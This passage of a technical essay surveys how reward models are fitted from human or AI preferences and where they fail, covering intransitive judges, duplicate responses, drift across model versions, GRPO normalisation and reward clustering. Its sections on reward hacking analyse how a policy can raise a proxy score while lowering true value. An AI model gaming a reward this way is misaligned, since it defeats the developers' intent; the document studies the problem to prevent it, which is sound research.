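Xing's main concern is a judge whose ability to see a difference varies from pair to pair. An answer may be much better than another because it avoids a subtle error that few annotators have time to check. Xing writes the log-odds that x beats y as

ℓ = η + β(R(x) − R(y))

where R is the value that the judge would assign after careful thought, β is the attention that the judge gives to this pair, and η is a bias towards one response, perhaps because of its format. Win rates near 50% can mean that the two values are close or that β is close to zero.

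Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most judgments of every pair favor the better item. In Xing's example, X is worth 2, Y is worth 1 and Z is worth 0, with no bias. At one setting, the judge picks X over Y 60% of the time, X over Z 60% of the time, and Y over Z 88% of the time. Bradley–Terry ranks Y first because Y's average win rate is 64% and X's is 60%. Y wins more often on average because its superiority to Z is obvious, while X's superiority to Z is hard to see. A constant threshold can't cause this reversal if the dataset covers every pair equally.

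A more flexible model wouldn't solve the problem. Xing proves that any values R and any levels of attention β can fit any win rates perfectly, given suitable biases. Even without bias, any values that rank each pair as the majority does fit the data, because β can vary to match the size of each preference. More labels of the same kind don't remove this ambiguity. To learn R, developers must assume something about attention, such as a constant β or a fixed threshold, or measure something other than choices.

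Even when the attention β is known, the number of labels needed to find out which of two responses is better grows with 1/β², so halving the attention quadruples it, and at β = 0 no number is enough. For a pair with log-odds of 0.1, which is a win rate of 52.5%, Xing's bound requires at least 324 labels to keep the chance of error at 5%.

Response time is another possible measurement. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried about 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still very little per judgment, and it comes from a perceptual task with known answers. People comparing long texts may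 be slow for many reasons besides a near-tie.

### What the network can distinguish

A reward model computes its scores from an internal representation of the text. If two responses have the same representation, they get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what happens as the representation becomes finer. They compare a reward model's loss with the lowest loss possible for anyone who knows the true win rates, and prove that the excess is the sum of two parts:

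- The embedding loss is the information lost because the representation merges responses that annotators treat differently.
- The agreement cost is the remaining misfit between the scores and the win rates that are visible through the representation.

In one example, pooled annotators prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two thirds of the time. A coarse representation that merges the first and third responses forces the model to predict 50% for that pair, although annotators prefer the first to the third only one third of the time. A finer representation separates all three, but no scores can match the preference rates, because the log-odds around the loop add up to 3 ln 2 and score differences around a loop always add up to zero.

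Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess loss with one term for merged responses and one for cycles. As the representation gets finer, the first term can't rise, but a lower bound on the second can't fall, because cycles hidden by merging become visible. The actual frequency of visible cycles may still go up and down. In experiments with simulated data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, adding dimensions lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

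That last finding needs careful interpretation because the theorem assumes that a finer representation keeps every distinction a coarser one makes. A model with the finer representation could then reproduce the coarser model's scores, so its lowest achievable loss can't be higher. If the total does increase, the cause must be how the scores were fitted or how much data was available.

For the judge who flips coins, a representation that merges A and B has an average excess loss of 0.14 in natural-log units, all of it embedding loss. Separating A and B lowers the total to 0.11. All of that is agreement cost, even though the judge has no cyclic preferences.

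Developers usually train the representation and the scores together, then shift the policy towards high-scoring responses. Dong and colleagues prove that repeating this process isn't guaranteed to reduce either source of loss. In their model, the process settles only when all responses still in use have the same score.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce several versions of the same answer that differ by a synonym or a comma. A judge can't choose between the versions, but including them changes the scores of other responses. Suppose the dataset for A, B and C gains an exact copy of A, again with equal numbers of labels for every pair. C now has two certain wins instead of one. The gap between A and B falls from 0.76 to 0.57, and the gap between B and C rises to 1.25. The model now predicts that C beats B 78% of the time, although the judge's opinion of B and C hasn't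 changed.

For a judge with a constant threshold, duplicates in a complete dataset change the gaps between scores but not their order. When annotators disagree, duplicates can change the order too. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a short answer to a detailed one, 60% prefer the short answer to a joke, and 75% prefer the detailed answer to the joke. The short answer has an average win rate of 60% and the detailed one 57.5%, so the short answer gets the higher score. If we add a second version of the joke and no annotator's preferences change, the detailed answer's average rises to 63.3% while the short answer's stays at 60%, so the detailed answer now ranks first.

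Procaccia and colleagues define an algorithm as robust to approximate clones if adding a response sufficiently similar to an existing one changes every score by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the new response nearly the same score as the one it resembles. The definition applies to datasets whose win rates match those of the whole population, which rules out sampling error. They prove that standard regularised Bradley–Terry fitting does not meet this definition.

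Their alternative gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, and they prove that it passes. In the example with the copied A, giving each copy half the weight would restore both gaps to 0.76. In their test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators, adding clones changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

The method needs a measure of similarity, such as the distance between numerical representations of two texts, and the proof assumes that similar texts have similar value to every annotator. This assumption is reasonable for synonyms but much less so for two medical answers that differ by the word "not", which may be close by this measure even though one is dangerous.

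## What a real-valued score prevents and what it leaves open

Fitting replaces a judge's ties and inconsistencies with one number per response. The gaps between these numbers are often wrong, and sometimes their order is too. But unlike an agent that follows the judge, one that always acts on the score can't lose money through a series of trades that ends where it started, even if the score is badly fitted.

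### Why a fixed score stops money pumps

Suppose an agent has option x₀, and a trader offers it x₁ at a price p₁, then x₂ at a price p₂, and so on. The agent accepts an offer only if the new option's score, minus the price, is at least as high as the score of what it has. Each trade it accepts therefore satisfies

pᵢ ≤ r(xᵢ) − r(xᵢ₋₁)

When we add these inequalities, all the scores in between cancel:

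p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ r(xₙ) − r(x₀)

The agent's total payments cannot exceed the rise in score. If the agent ends up with the option it started with, the rise is zero, so it has paid nothing overall.

The free-swap pump that worked on the threshold judge fails at the first offer. With scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 for A, B and C, the agent refuses to trade C for B because it acts on the 0.6 gap between them, which the judge could not detect.

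A real-valued score protects the agent only from losses as measured by that score. Suppose C is the best option and A the worst, but a reward model scores A at 1.2 and C at 0. The agent will then pay up to 1.2 to exchange C for A. A trader can't profit by repeating the exchange, because the agent would take C back only if the trader paid it at least 1.2.

The same reasoning covers training. If every update raises a policy's average score, the policy can never return to an earlier version.

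The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The agent uses only one score.
- The score stays the same over time.
- An option's score doesn't depend on what the agent compares it with.
- The agent acts on every difference in score, however small.

### Scores that change

Suppose a reward model scores B one point above A, but after retraining it scores A one point above B. An agent that starts with A will pay almost a point for B before the retraining and almost a point to get A back afterwards. Each trade was good according to the score at the time, yet the agent has lost nearly two points. If the new score is more accurate, the second trade corrects a mistake and the loss is part of learning. This would become a money pump only if the scores kept reversing and the trader knew when they would.

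Scores that depend on the comparison do not prevent cycles. NVIDIA's pairwise judge, described earlier, gives a response a new helpfulness score in each comparison. Such a judge could score B at 4 and A at 3, then C at 4 and B at 3, then A at 4 and C at 3, and these verdicts form a cycle. The terms no longer cancel, because B counts as 4 in one inequality and 3 in the next. Averaging each response's scores over a fixed set of comparisons gives it a single score again, which is 3.5 for all three here, but the averages may change whenever the set does.

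### Tolerances and drift

If an agent treats scores within ε of each other as tied, its preferences form a semiorder with threshold ε, and the free-swap pump works again. The loss can also build up without a trader. Suppose a developer replaces a model whenever the new version's average score is at most ε below the current one's, perhaps because the new version is cheaper to run. After n replacements, the average score can fall by as much as nε. With ε = 0.1 and n = 50, that is a drop of 5. In that case, under the Bradley–Terry model, each version would win 52.5% of comparisons with its successor, but the original would win 99.3% of comparisons with the last.

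The developer can prevent this by comparing every new version with the original. No version can then score more than 0.1 below the original, however many there are. But improvements made along the way can still be lost. If the twentieth version scores 3 points above the original, later versions could still fall to 0.1 below the original. Comparing each candidate with the best version so far prevents that too. The same comparison also works for a judge with a threshold, much like EJT's policy of refusing anything worse than a rejected option.

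Medical researchers call this kind of drift "biocreep". A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new treatment then becomes the standard for the next trial, the losses can add up. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. Patients who don't keep to their assigned treatment worsen the problem by making the two groups more alike. If 10% of them cross over to the other group, the chance of wrongly declaring a treatment non-inferior can rise from the nominal 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. For trials of migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin at least partly on the older drug's original comparison with a placebo.

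Small differences can also add up to change what a product is for. In the United States, a manufacturer can get a medical device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces a test for the origin of tumours, cleared in 2008, back to software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, and from there to a 1995 test for illegal drugs. All three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database.

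The European Union's code of practice for AI developers limits such chains. Its safety chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lets a developer skip parts of the risk assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on capability tests must be no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The reference must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter came out, so a model that skipped parts of the assessment can't be the reference for the next one.

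A tolerance can do more damage when an agent is able to change itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step and discounts each later step by a factor γ. If the agent accepts any action within ε of the best, the value it can lose from step t onwards is, up to a constant factor,

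min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this reaches 10 by step 45, and 10 is the most the agent could still gain. Discounted to step 1, a loss of 10 that starts at step 45 is less than 0.1, so the agent may accept a modification that causes that loss.

Tětek and colleagues contrast this with an agent that always picks the best action by its own utility function, but whose function is wrong by up to ε per step. This agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) at any step, which is 2 in this example. An agent with a tolerance need not deteriorate, but in the worst case a small fixed error in the score does less harm than an equally small tolerance in acting on it.

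### Drift in win rates

A developer may have access only to win rates. Suppose each version of a model wins 51% of comparisons with its successor. Under Bradley–Terry, this corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04. After 100 such steps the gap is 4, and the first version wins 98% of comparisons with the last.

The developer needs about 20,000 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting one of these steps at the usual 5% significance level. With 1,000 comparisons per step, the test would detect only about 9 of the 100 declines. If the developer rejected those versions and kept the other 91, the original would still beat the last version 97% of the time.

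The total decline is much easier to detect. If the first and last versions were compared six times, the first would win all six about 90% of the time. Two equally good versions would produce a 6–0 result, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

The developers of the chess program Stockfish regularly face this problem when they test small changes by playing the new version against the old one. They don't require an improvement from a change that only simplifies the code. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, they check whether the results fit better with a gain of 0.25 points or a loss of 1.75 on the normalised Elo scale, which is described in Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*. The commit record in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250724-0756* (2025) describes a simplification that passed after 317,280 games, of which the new version won 81,589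 and lost 81,678. Chance could easily produce a difference of 89 games, so the test could not show whether the program had become slightly weaker.

Comparisons with older versions show whether such changes add up. Next Chess Move plays 20,000 games between each development version of Stockfish and Stockfish 14, and the Stockfish project reports that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17. The small changes have added up to a gain because the developers also add changes that have passed a test for improvement.

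The 98% figure depends on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of successive steps add up. Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker condition. It requires only that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Under this condition alone, the first version might beat the last only 51% of the time. If each version is good at something different, even this condition may not hold. Comparing the first and last versions directly is useful in every case because it doesn't depend on how the steps combine.

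### Several scores in order of priority

An agent that uses more than one score can still have transitive preferences. For example, it can compare options by accuracy and use warmth only to break exact ties. Cycles become possible when it also treats small differences in accuracy as ties, as the employer did with the job applicants' intelligence.

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) builds this pattern into a reward model. On each reward rᵢ, ties work as in the Rao–Kupper model, and the chance that x is significantly better than y is

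P(x ≻ᵢ y) = σ(αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ))

where εᵢ is the tolerance and a larger αᵢ means less randomness. With two rewards, the overall chance that the judge prefers x is

P(x ≻ y) = P(x ≻₁ y) + P(x ~₁ y) × P(x ≻₂ y)

Hüyük and colleagues show with three options that these preferences can be intransitive. Both tolerances are 1:

| Option | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| x | −0.6 | 2 |
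| y | 0 | 0 |
| z | 0.6 | −2 |

Without randomness, they form the same kind of cycle as the job applicants, with x beating y and y beating z on the second reward, but z beating x on the first. A single reward with a tolerance can't produce a cycle, because its preferences form a semiorder.

With α = 1, the formula from Hüyük and colleagues gives the three wins probabilities of 48%, 48% and 55%, although they state that all three are above one half. The opposite verdicts have probabilities of 42%, 42% and 43%, and the remaining cases give no preference. Each option in the loop still beats the next more often than it loses to it, so the conclusion stands. With α = 2, all three wins have probabilities of about 60%.

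They also fitted the model to US liver transplants, using data on 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs. They measured need by how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit by how many days the transplant would add. In the fitted model, no benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than about 65 days. When they fitted a single score to the same data, a large enough benefit could outweigh any difference in need.

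With the fitted numbers, the model ranks three patients in a cycle if each would die 40 days sooner without a transplant than the one before, but would gain 60 fewer days from it. The first two are similar in need, so the model ranks the first higher because of the larger benefit. It ranks the second above the third for the same reason. But the third patient's need exceeds the first's by 80 days, so the model ranks the third above the first. The model only approximates real transplant decisions, so this doesn't show that those decisions cycle. But anyone who used the model to allocate organs would need a further rule for choosing among these three patients.

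### A consistent score can still be hacked

Suppose now that all four assumptions hold. The score can still differ from what its designers care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a policy can raise one reward while lowering another. They write J₁(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward function, and J₂(π) for the same average under the proxy, the function that the designers actually optimise. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

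J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable. They are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A function that gives every policy the same value is trivial, which makes it unhackable but useless.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The proxy gives 1 point per room. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable, since cleaning more rooms is always better. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2.5 together, yet the proxy scores the two rooms higher. Treating unequal rooms as equal is safe only if the differences are small enough compared with the value of an extra room.

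A threshold judge can produce a hackable score even if the score ranks every response correctly. In the earlier example, A was worth 0 and C was worth 1.2, and B could be worth anything from 0.2 to 1.0 without affecting the fitted scores of 0, 0.76 and 1.52. Suppose that B is really worth 0.9, and compare two policies:

| Policy | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
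| C 62.5% of the time, otherwise A | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the average score and lowers the average value. The score ranks A, B and C correctly but places B too close to A, which matters when policies choose at random.

### Why almost every imperfect score is hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy and the true reward are hackable on any sufficiently rich set of policies, unless the two are equivalent or one of them is trivial. Skalse's summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, includes a short proof for policies whose actions may depend on past events. Such policies can therefore choose a plan at random and stick to it.

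Suppose that a true reward function and a proxy are both non-trivial and that the pair is unhackable. Then some policy is best under both functions, and some policy is worst under both. Following the best policy with some probability and the worst otherwise can give any value in between. Any other policy π therefore has the same true value as the mixture that follows the best policy with some probability α, and the same proxy value as the mixture that does so with some probability β. If α and β differed, a mixture halfway between these two would be better than π under one function and worse under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α equals β for every policy, and both functions rank the policies by α.

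The table gives an example of this argument. B has the same true value as a mixture that produces C 75% of the time, and the same score as a mixture that produces C 50% of the time. The policy in the table produces C 62.5% of the time, which is halfway between the two.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose actions based only on the current state, assuming a finite number of states and actions. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length satisfies this if we treat the text so far as the state. The set of policies must also contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. When a policy chooses among complete responses to a single prompt, two rewards are equivalent only if r₂ = a·r₁ + b with a > 0, so the relative distances between responses must match exactly. Comparisons by a threshold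 judge don't provide enough information to determine those distances.

Considering only policies with high scores doesn't prevent wrong rankings, because these policies still include an open set. In the example, a policy that chooses C 96% of the time and A otherwise has an average score of 1.459 and a true value of 1.152. A policy that chooses C 90% of the time and B otherwise has a lower average score, 1.444, but a higher true value, 1.170. Considering only nearly deterministic policies fails for the same reason.

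Exceptions exist when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward on such a set has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this proof needs another condition. Each policy has a vector recording how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and the result fails if the vectors for all the policies lie on a single line. This condition rules out only unusual cases. In his summary, Skalse doubts that the exceptions are of much practical use, because the proxies can be tiny changes to the true reward, and designers would already have to know the true reward to construct them.

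### From hackable to hacked

In the example with B worth 0.9, the policy with the highest average score always chooses C, which is in fact the best response. An optimiser that reached this policy would do no harm, even though the score is hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and counts even policies an optimiser is unlikely to find. They suggest ignoring errors below some size or estimating how likely an optimiser is to encounter them.

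*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition of hackability from Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The fitted score for A, B and C is not hackable by this definition, because the policy that maximises it always chooses C.

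The amount of optimisation can also affect the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies families of policies in which one parameter controls how strongly they favour high proxy scores. Under fairly general conditions, the average true reward changes direction at most once as the parameter increases. If it rises and then falls, stopping at the peak avoids the decline, but finding the peak requires some measure of the true reward.

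Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", and recommend validating a trained policy before deploying it. The recommendation is sensible, but the conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which treats a difference of 0.018 the same as a catastrophic one. A limit on the size of the errors would be more informative. If every policy's average score is within e of its true value, a policy that scores higher than another can be at most 2e worse than it, no matter how many steps the optimiser took to reach it. But the limit has to hold for every policy the optimiser might reach, including those that produce responses unlike any in the training data.

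### Imperfect world models

An agent can also have the right reward but wrong expectations about what its actions will do. To plan, an agent can use a world model, which is a learned prediction of how the environment responds to each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if some policy does better than another under the model but worse in the real environment. This is the same definition as for reward hacking, with predictions in place of rewards.

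The original proof doesn't carry over directly, because a policy's value depends linearly on the rewards but not linearly on the predicted probabilities. The new proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value in the model and lowers its real value, the model is exploitable. If there is no such change anywhere in an open set of policies, the order of all policies by value must be the same in the model and the environment. The result also covers reward functions, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues follows from it.

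For finite sets of policies, a safe but non-equivalent world model may not exist. The paper's counterexample has three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same order. All the models are therefore safe, but they are also all equivalent.

The paper then allows for small errors. A model is ε-exploitable only if it ranks two policies in the wrong order and the gap is larger than ε both in the model and in reality. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let d be the largest error in the predicted probability of any set of next states. The model is not ε-exploitable as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

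H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/d)] / 2

With d = 0.01 and ε = 1, this gives a horizon of 11 steps. To plan about ten times as far with the same tolerance, the agent needs predictions a hundred times as accurate, since the horizon is 101 steps when d = 0.0001.

Within the safe horizon, the model's estimate of every policy's value is provably within ε of the real value. A series of changes that each look like an improvement in the model can therefore lower the real value by at most 2ε in total, however many changes there are. By contrast, a tolerance between successive versions allows losses to accumulate without limit.

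## How optimisation uses score differences that mean nothing

An agent that acts on every difference in score, however small, is safe from money pumps. But two equally good responses almost never get exactly the same score, so the agent also acts on differences that mean nothing. Where a judge would report a tie, the reward model scores one response higher, and training moves the policy towards that response.

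Some score gaps between tied responses are correct, like the one that put B above A in the running example. Other gaps come from quirks of the network or habits of the annotators. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, illustrate this with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave these scores:

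| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 |

Strýcová and Hsieh both won the women's doubles, but their scores are 6.5 points apart. The seven scores average −12.4, so a policy that learned from this group would name Djokovic more often and Cabal less often, although both answers are right. Viswanathan and colleagues call it oversensitivity when a reward model gives different scores to equally good responses.

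Some of a reward model's choices depend on score gaps that can be reversed by rounding the model's numbers. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) compares reward models with copies stored at 4-bit precision, which are cheaper to run but give slightly different scores. One small model's accuracy on RewardBench only fell from 88.41% to 88.38%, but 119 of its 2,985 verdicts changed: 60 became wrong and 59 became right. In another test, models picked the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems. Across six combinations of model and 4-bit format, the copy picked a different solution from the original for between 14.6% and 65.7% of problems, but the final answer changed for only 2.6% to 9.6%, so most of the switches were between solutions with the same answer.

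Switching between equivalent solutions does little harm when a developer only wants one of them. But training repeats the choice many thousands of times, and a popular training algorithm first enlarges the differences between their scores.

### Dividing by a small spread

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several responses to the same prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each response:

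Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on a common scale, but it also erases the difference between large and small gaps:

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
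| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.118 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 | 0.01118 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the top response in the first group would beat the bottom one 95% of the time, and in the second group it would win 50.7% of the time, yet both groups produce the same advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the general rule that adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. If seven of eight responses have equal scores and the eighth is slightly higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the rest get −0.35, as if the eighth were the only correct answer. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the score difference. Developers usually add a small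 constant to the denominator of the advantage, but it matters only when the spread of the scores is about as small as the constant.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as a true value plus noise. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives the advantages in every group the same total variance, whether it comes from differences in true value or from noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for 20% of the variance in the advantages, but if their standard deviation is only 0.1, it accounts for 96%. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related bound, in which halving the spread of the rewards at least quadruples the minimum error in the update if the noise stays the same.

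Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary chat prompts with and without dividing by the spread of rewards within each group. Removing the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judges the answers, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It also raised the win rate on creative-writing prompts in another test from 61.1% to 68.1%. On maths problems, where a program gave exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. A variant called Dr. GRPO also drops the division, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. Another option is to divide by the spread of rewards across the whole batch of prompts, so that a group with tiny reward gaps gets tiny advantages.

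These remedies make the policy update smaller but don't change its direction. Without the division, the advantages in the second group are a hundredth of those in the first, but they still favour the response that scored 2.03. If the small gaps were random, their effects would tend to cancel over many groups. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that they often aren't random, because a reward model's error depends on the text and the policy can learn what triggers it. For example, a reward model's slight preference for famous players would shift the policy in the same direction on every question about tennis.

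In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training an image generator with one reward model produced oversaturated pictures and training with another produced unnaturally dark ones, while the scores kept rising. They attribute this to an "illusory advantage" that arises when GRPO divides nearly identical scores by their small spread. To fix this, they compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward.

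The win-rate method reduced the problem in experiments, but win rates don't remove meaningless gaps by themselves. If a pairwise judge always prefers the slightly darker of two images, four images get win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Normalising these gives the same advantages as in the table. The method therefore depends on the pairwise judge having weaker biases than the model that scores images one at a time.

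### Measuring what accuracy misses

Viswanathan and colleagues assume that the responses to a prompt fall into whole-number classes of utility, and that all responses in a class are equally good. They then measure a reward model in two ways, treating gaps of up to ε as ties:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that a better response scores more than ε above a worse one.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other. Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity.

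Most benchmarks pair a better response with a worse one, so they test only whether a reward model scores the better one higher. A reward model can get full marks and still never give two equally good responses the same score.

To see how, suppose that a response's score is

r = s·u + d + η

where u is its class, s is the distance between classes, d is a constant, and η is an error spread uniformly between −s/2 and s/2. Such errors are too small to put a worse response above a better one. From here on, all distances are in units of s, so neighbouring classes are 1 apart.

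The scores of two responses in the same class differ only by their errors. The difference between the errors is most likely to be near 0 and can't exceed 1 in either direction. The probability that it is larger than ε is (1 − ε)², so

specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε)

For responses in neighbouring classes, the score gap is 1 plus the difference between the errors. The gap is ε or less only if the errors cancel at least 1 − ε of the distance between classes. This happens with probability ε²/2, so

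discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

Raising the tolerance improves specificity at the expense of discriminative ability:

| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 94.4% | 55.6% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 77.8% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The average is 1/2 + ε − 3ε²/4, which never exceeds 5/6. No tolerance can do better because a gap of a given size, such as 0.5, can occur within a class or between two neighbouring classes.

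Cut-offs can also be placed according to where the scores lie. The classes don't overlap in this model, so a developer who puts cut-offs midway between them and rewards each response with its class number gets 100% on both measures. Ties also become transitive, whereas a tolerance produces a semiorder. But the developer has to know where the classes are, because a cut-off through the middle of a class separates half of its pairs.

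With normally distributed errors the classes overlap, so no method is perfect. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the midpoint cut-off still has a higher average than any tolerance below 1. If the errors' standard deviation is a quarter of the distance between classes, the cut-off scores about 95.5% on both discriminative ability and specificity, while the best tolerance scores 88% and 90%. With much larger errors, the cut-off's lead can shrink to about one percentage point.

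### Reward clustering

In practice nobody knows the classes, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each prompt. Their algorithm, called reward clustering, needs no further training of the reward model:

1. Run the reward model four times on each response with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units. The spread of the four scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
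2. For every pair of responses, calculate the probability that their rewards differ by less than a chosen amount Δ.
3. Group the responses into clusters so that, for every pair in a cluster, this probability is above a chosen level p*.
4. Rank the clusters by average score and give their members whole-number rewards in that order.

Step 2 treats the two rewards as independent normal variables. If m is the difference between their scores and s is now the combined uncertainty √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), then

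P(tie) = Φ((Δ − m)/s) − Φ((−Δ − m)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and p* is 0.8. The researchers chose the settings using 13 handwritten prompts with labelled classes, and the whole procedure made training about 15% slower.

If we ignore the uncertainty, these settings divide the seven Wimbledon answers into two clusters. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh all get the same higher reward, so the policy no longer gains anything by choosing one of them over another. Cabal and Farah were winners, but they fall in the lower cluster with Sock and Hingis. Clustering can remove small gaps, but it can't correct large errors, and here it also erases the correct ranking of Cabal above Sock.

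When two responses have the same average score, the formula gives a lower probability of a tie as their scores become more uncertain. If each response has a dropout standard deviation above about 5.5, that probability falls below 0.8, and the algorithm puts them in different clusters even though their scores give no evidence that either is better.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps continuous scores and reduces the influence of uncertain ones. In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A wordy response full of buzzwords scores 20 and a good short one scores 8. The group mean is 9, so GRPO gives the wordy response an advantage of 1.66 and the good one −0.15. The paper's reward model also predicts a range for each score, and responses with wide ranges count for less. This helps if the wordy response has a wide range.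 But a reward model can also produce a meaningless preference with low estimated uncertainty, and then neither a predicted range nor dropout will reveal the problem.

### Why tied neighbours can't all share a cluster

Suppose that six responses score 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, and that a gap of up to 10 counts as a tie. Each response ties with its neighbours. Single-linkage clustering merges two clusters whenever their closest members tie. It would put 0 with 6, then add 12 because it ties with 6, and so on until all six were in one cluster. The first and last would then get the same reward despite a difference of 30. The sorites paradox involves the same mistake of assuming that small differences cannot add up to a large one.

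Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* calls this effect "chaining". Single linkage requires only a path of ties between the members of a cluster. Complete linkage, which Viswanathan and colleagues use, merges two clusters only if their most distant members tie, so every pair in a cluster must tie directly. When p* is at least 0.5, the scores in a cluster differ by at most Δ, however many responses it contains.

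Clustering the six scores could give {0, 6}, {12, 18} and {24, 30}. The scores 6 and 12 then get different rewards, although they are as close as 0 and 6, which share one. GRPO makes this separation larger. With the original scores, the advantages of neighbouring responses differ by 0.59. With the clustered rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, three of those five gaps disappear and the other two grow to 1.22.

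The result also depends on which other responses are in the group. On their own, responses with scores of 5 and 12 would tie. If the group also contains 0 and 17, complete linkage forms {0, 5} and {12, 17}, so 12 beats 5. This dependence breaks one of the assumptions behind the protection from money pumps, that a response's score doesn't depend on what it is compared with. But it can't create a strict cycle if the uncertainty is the same for every response, because a higher score then never gets a lower reward.

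### Results on prompts with several right answers

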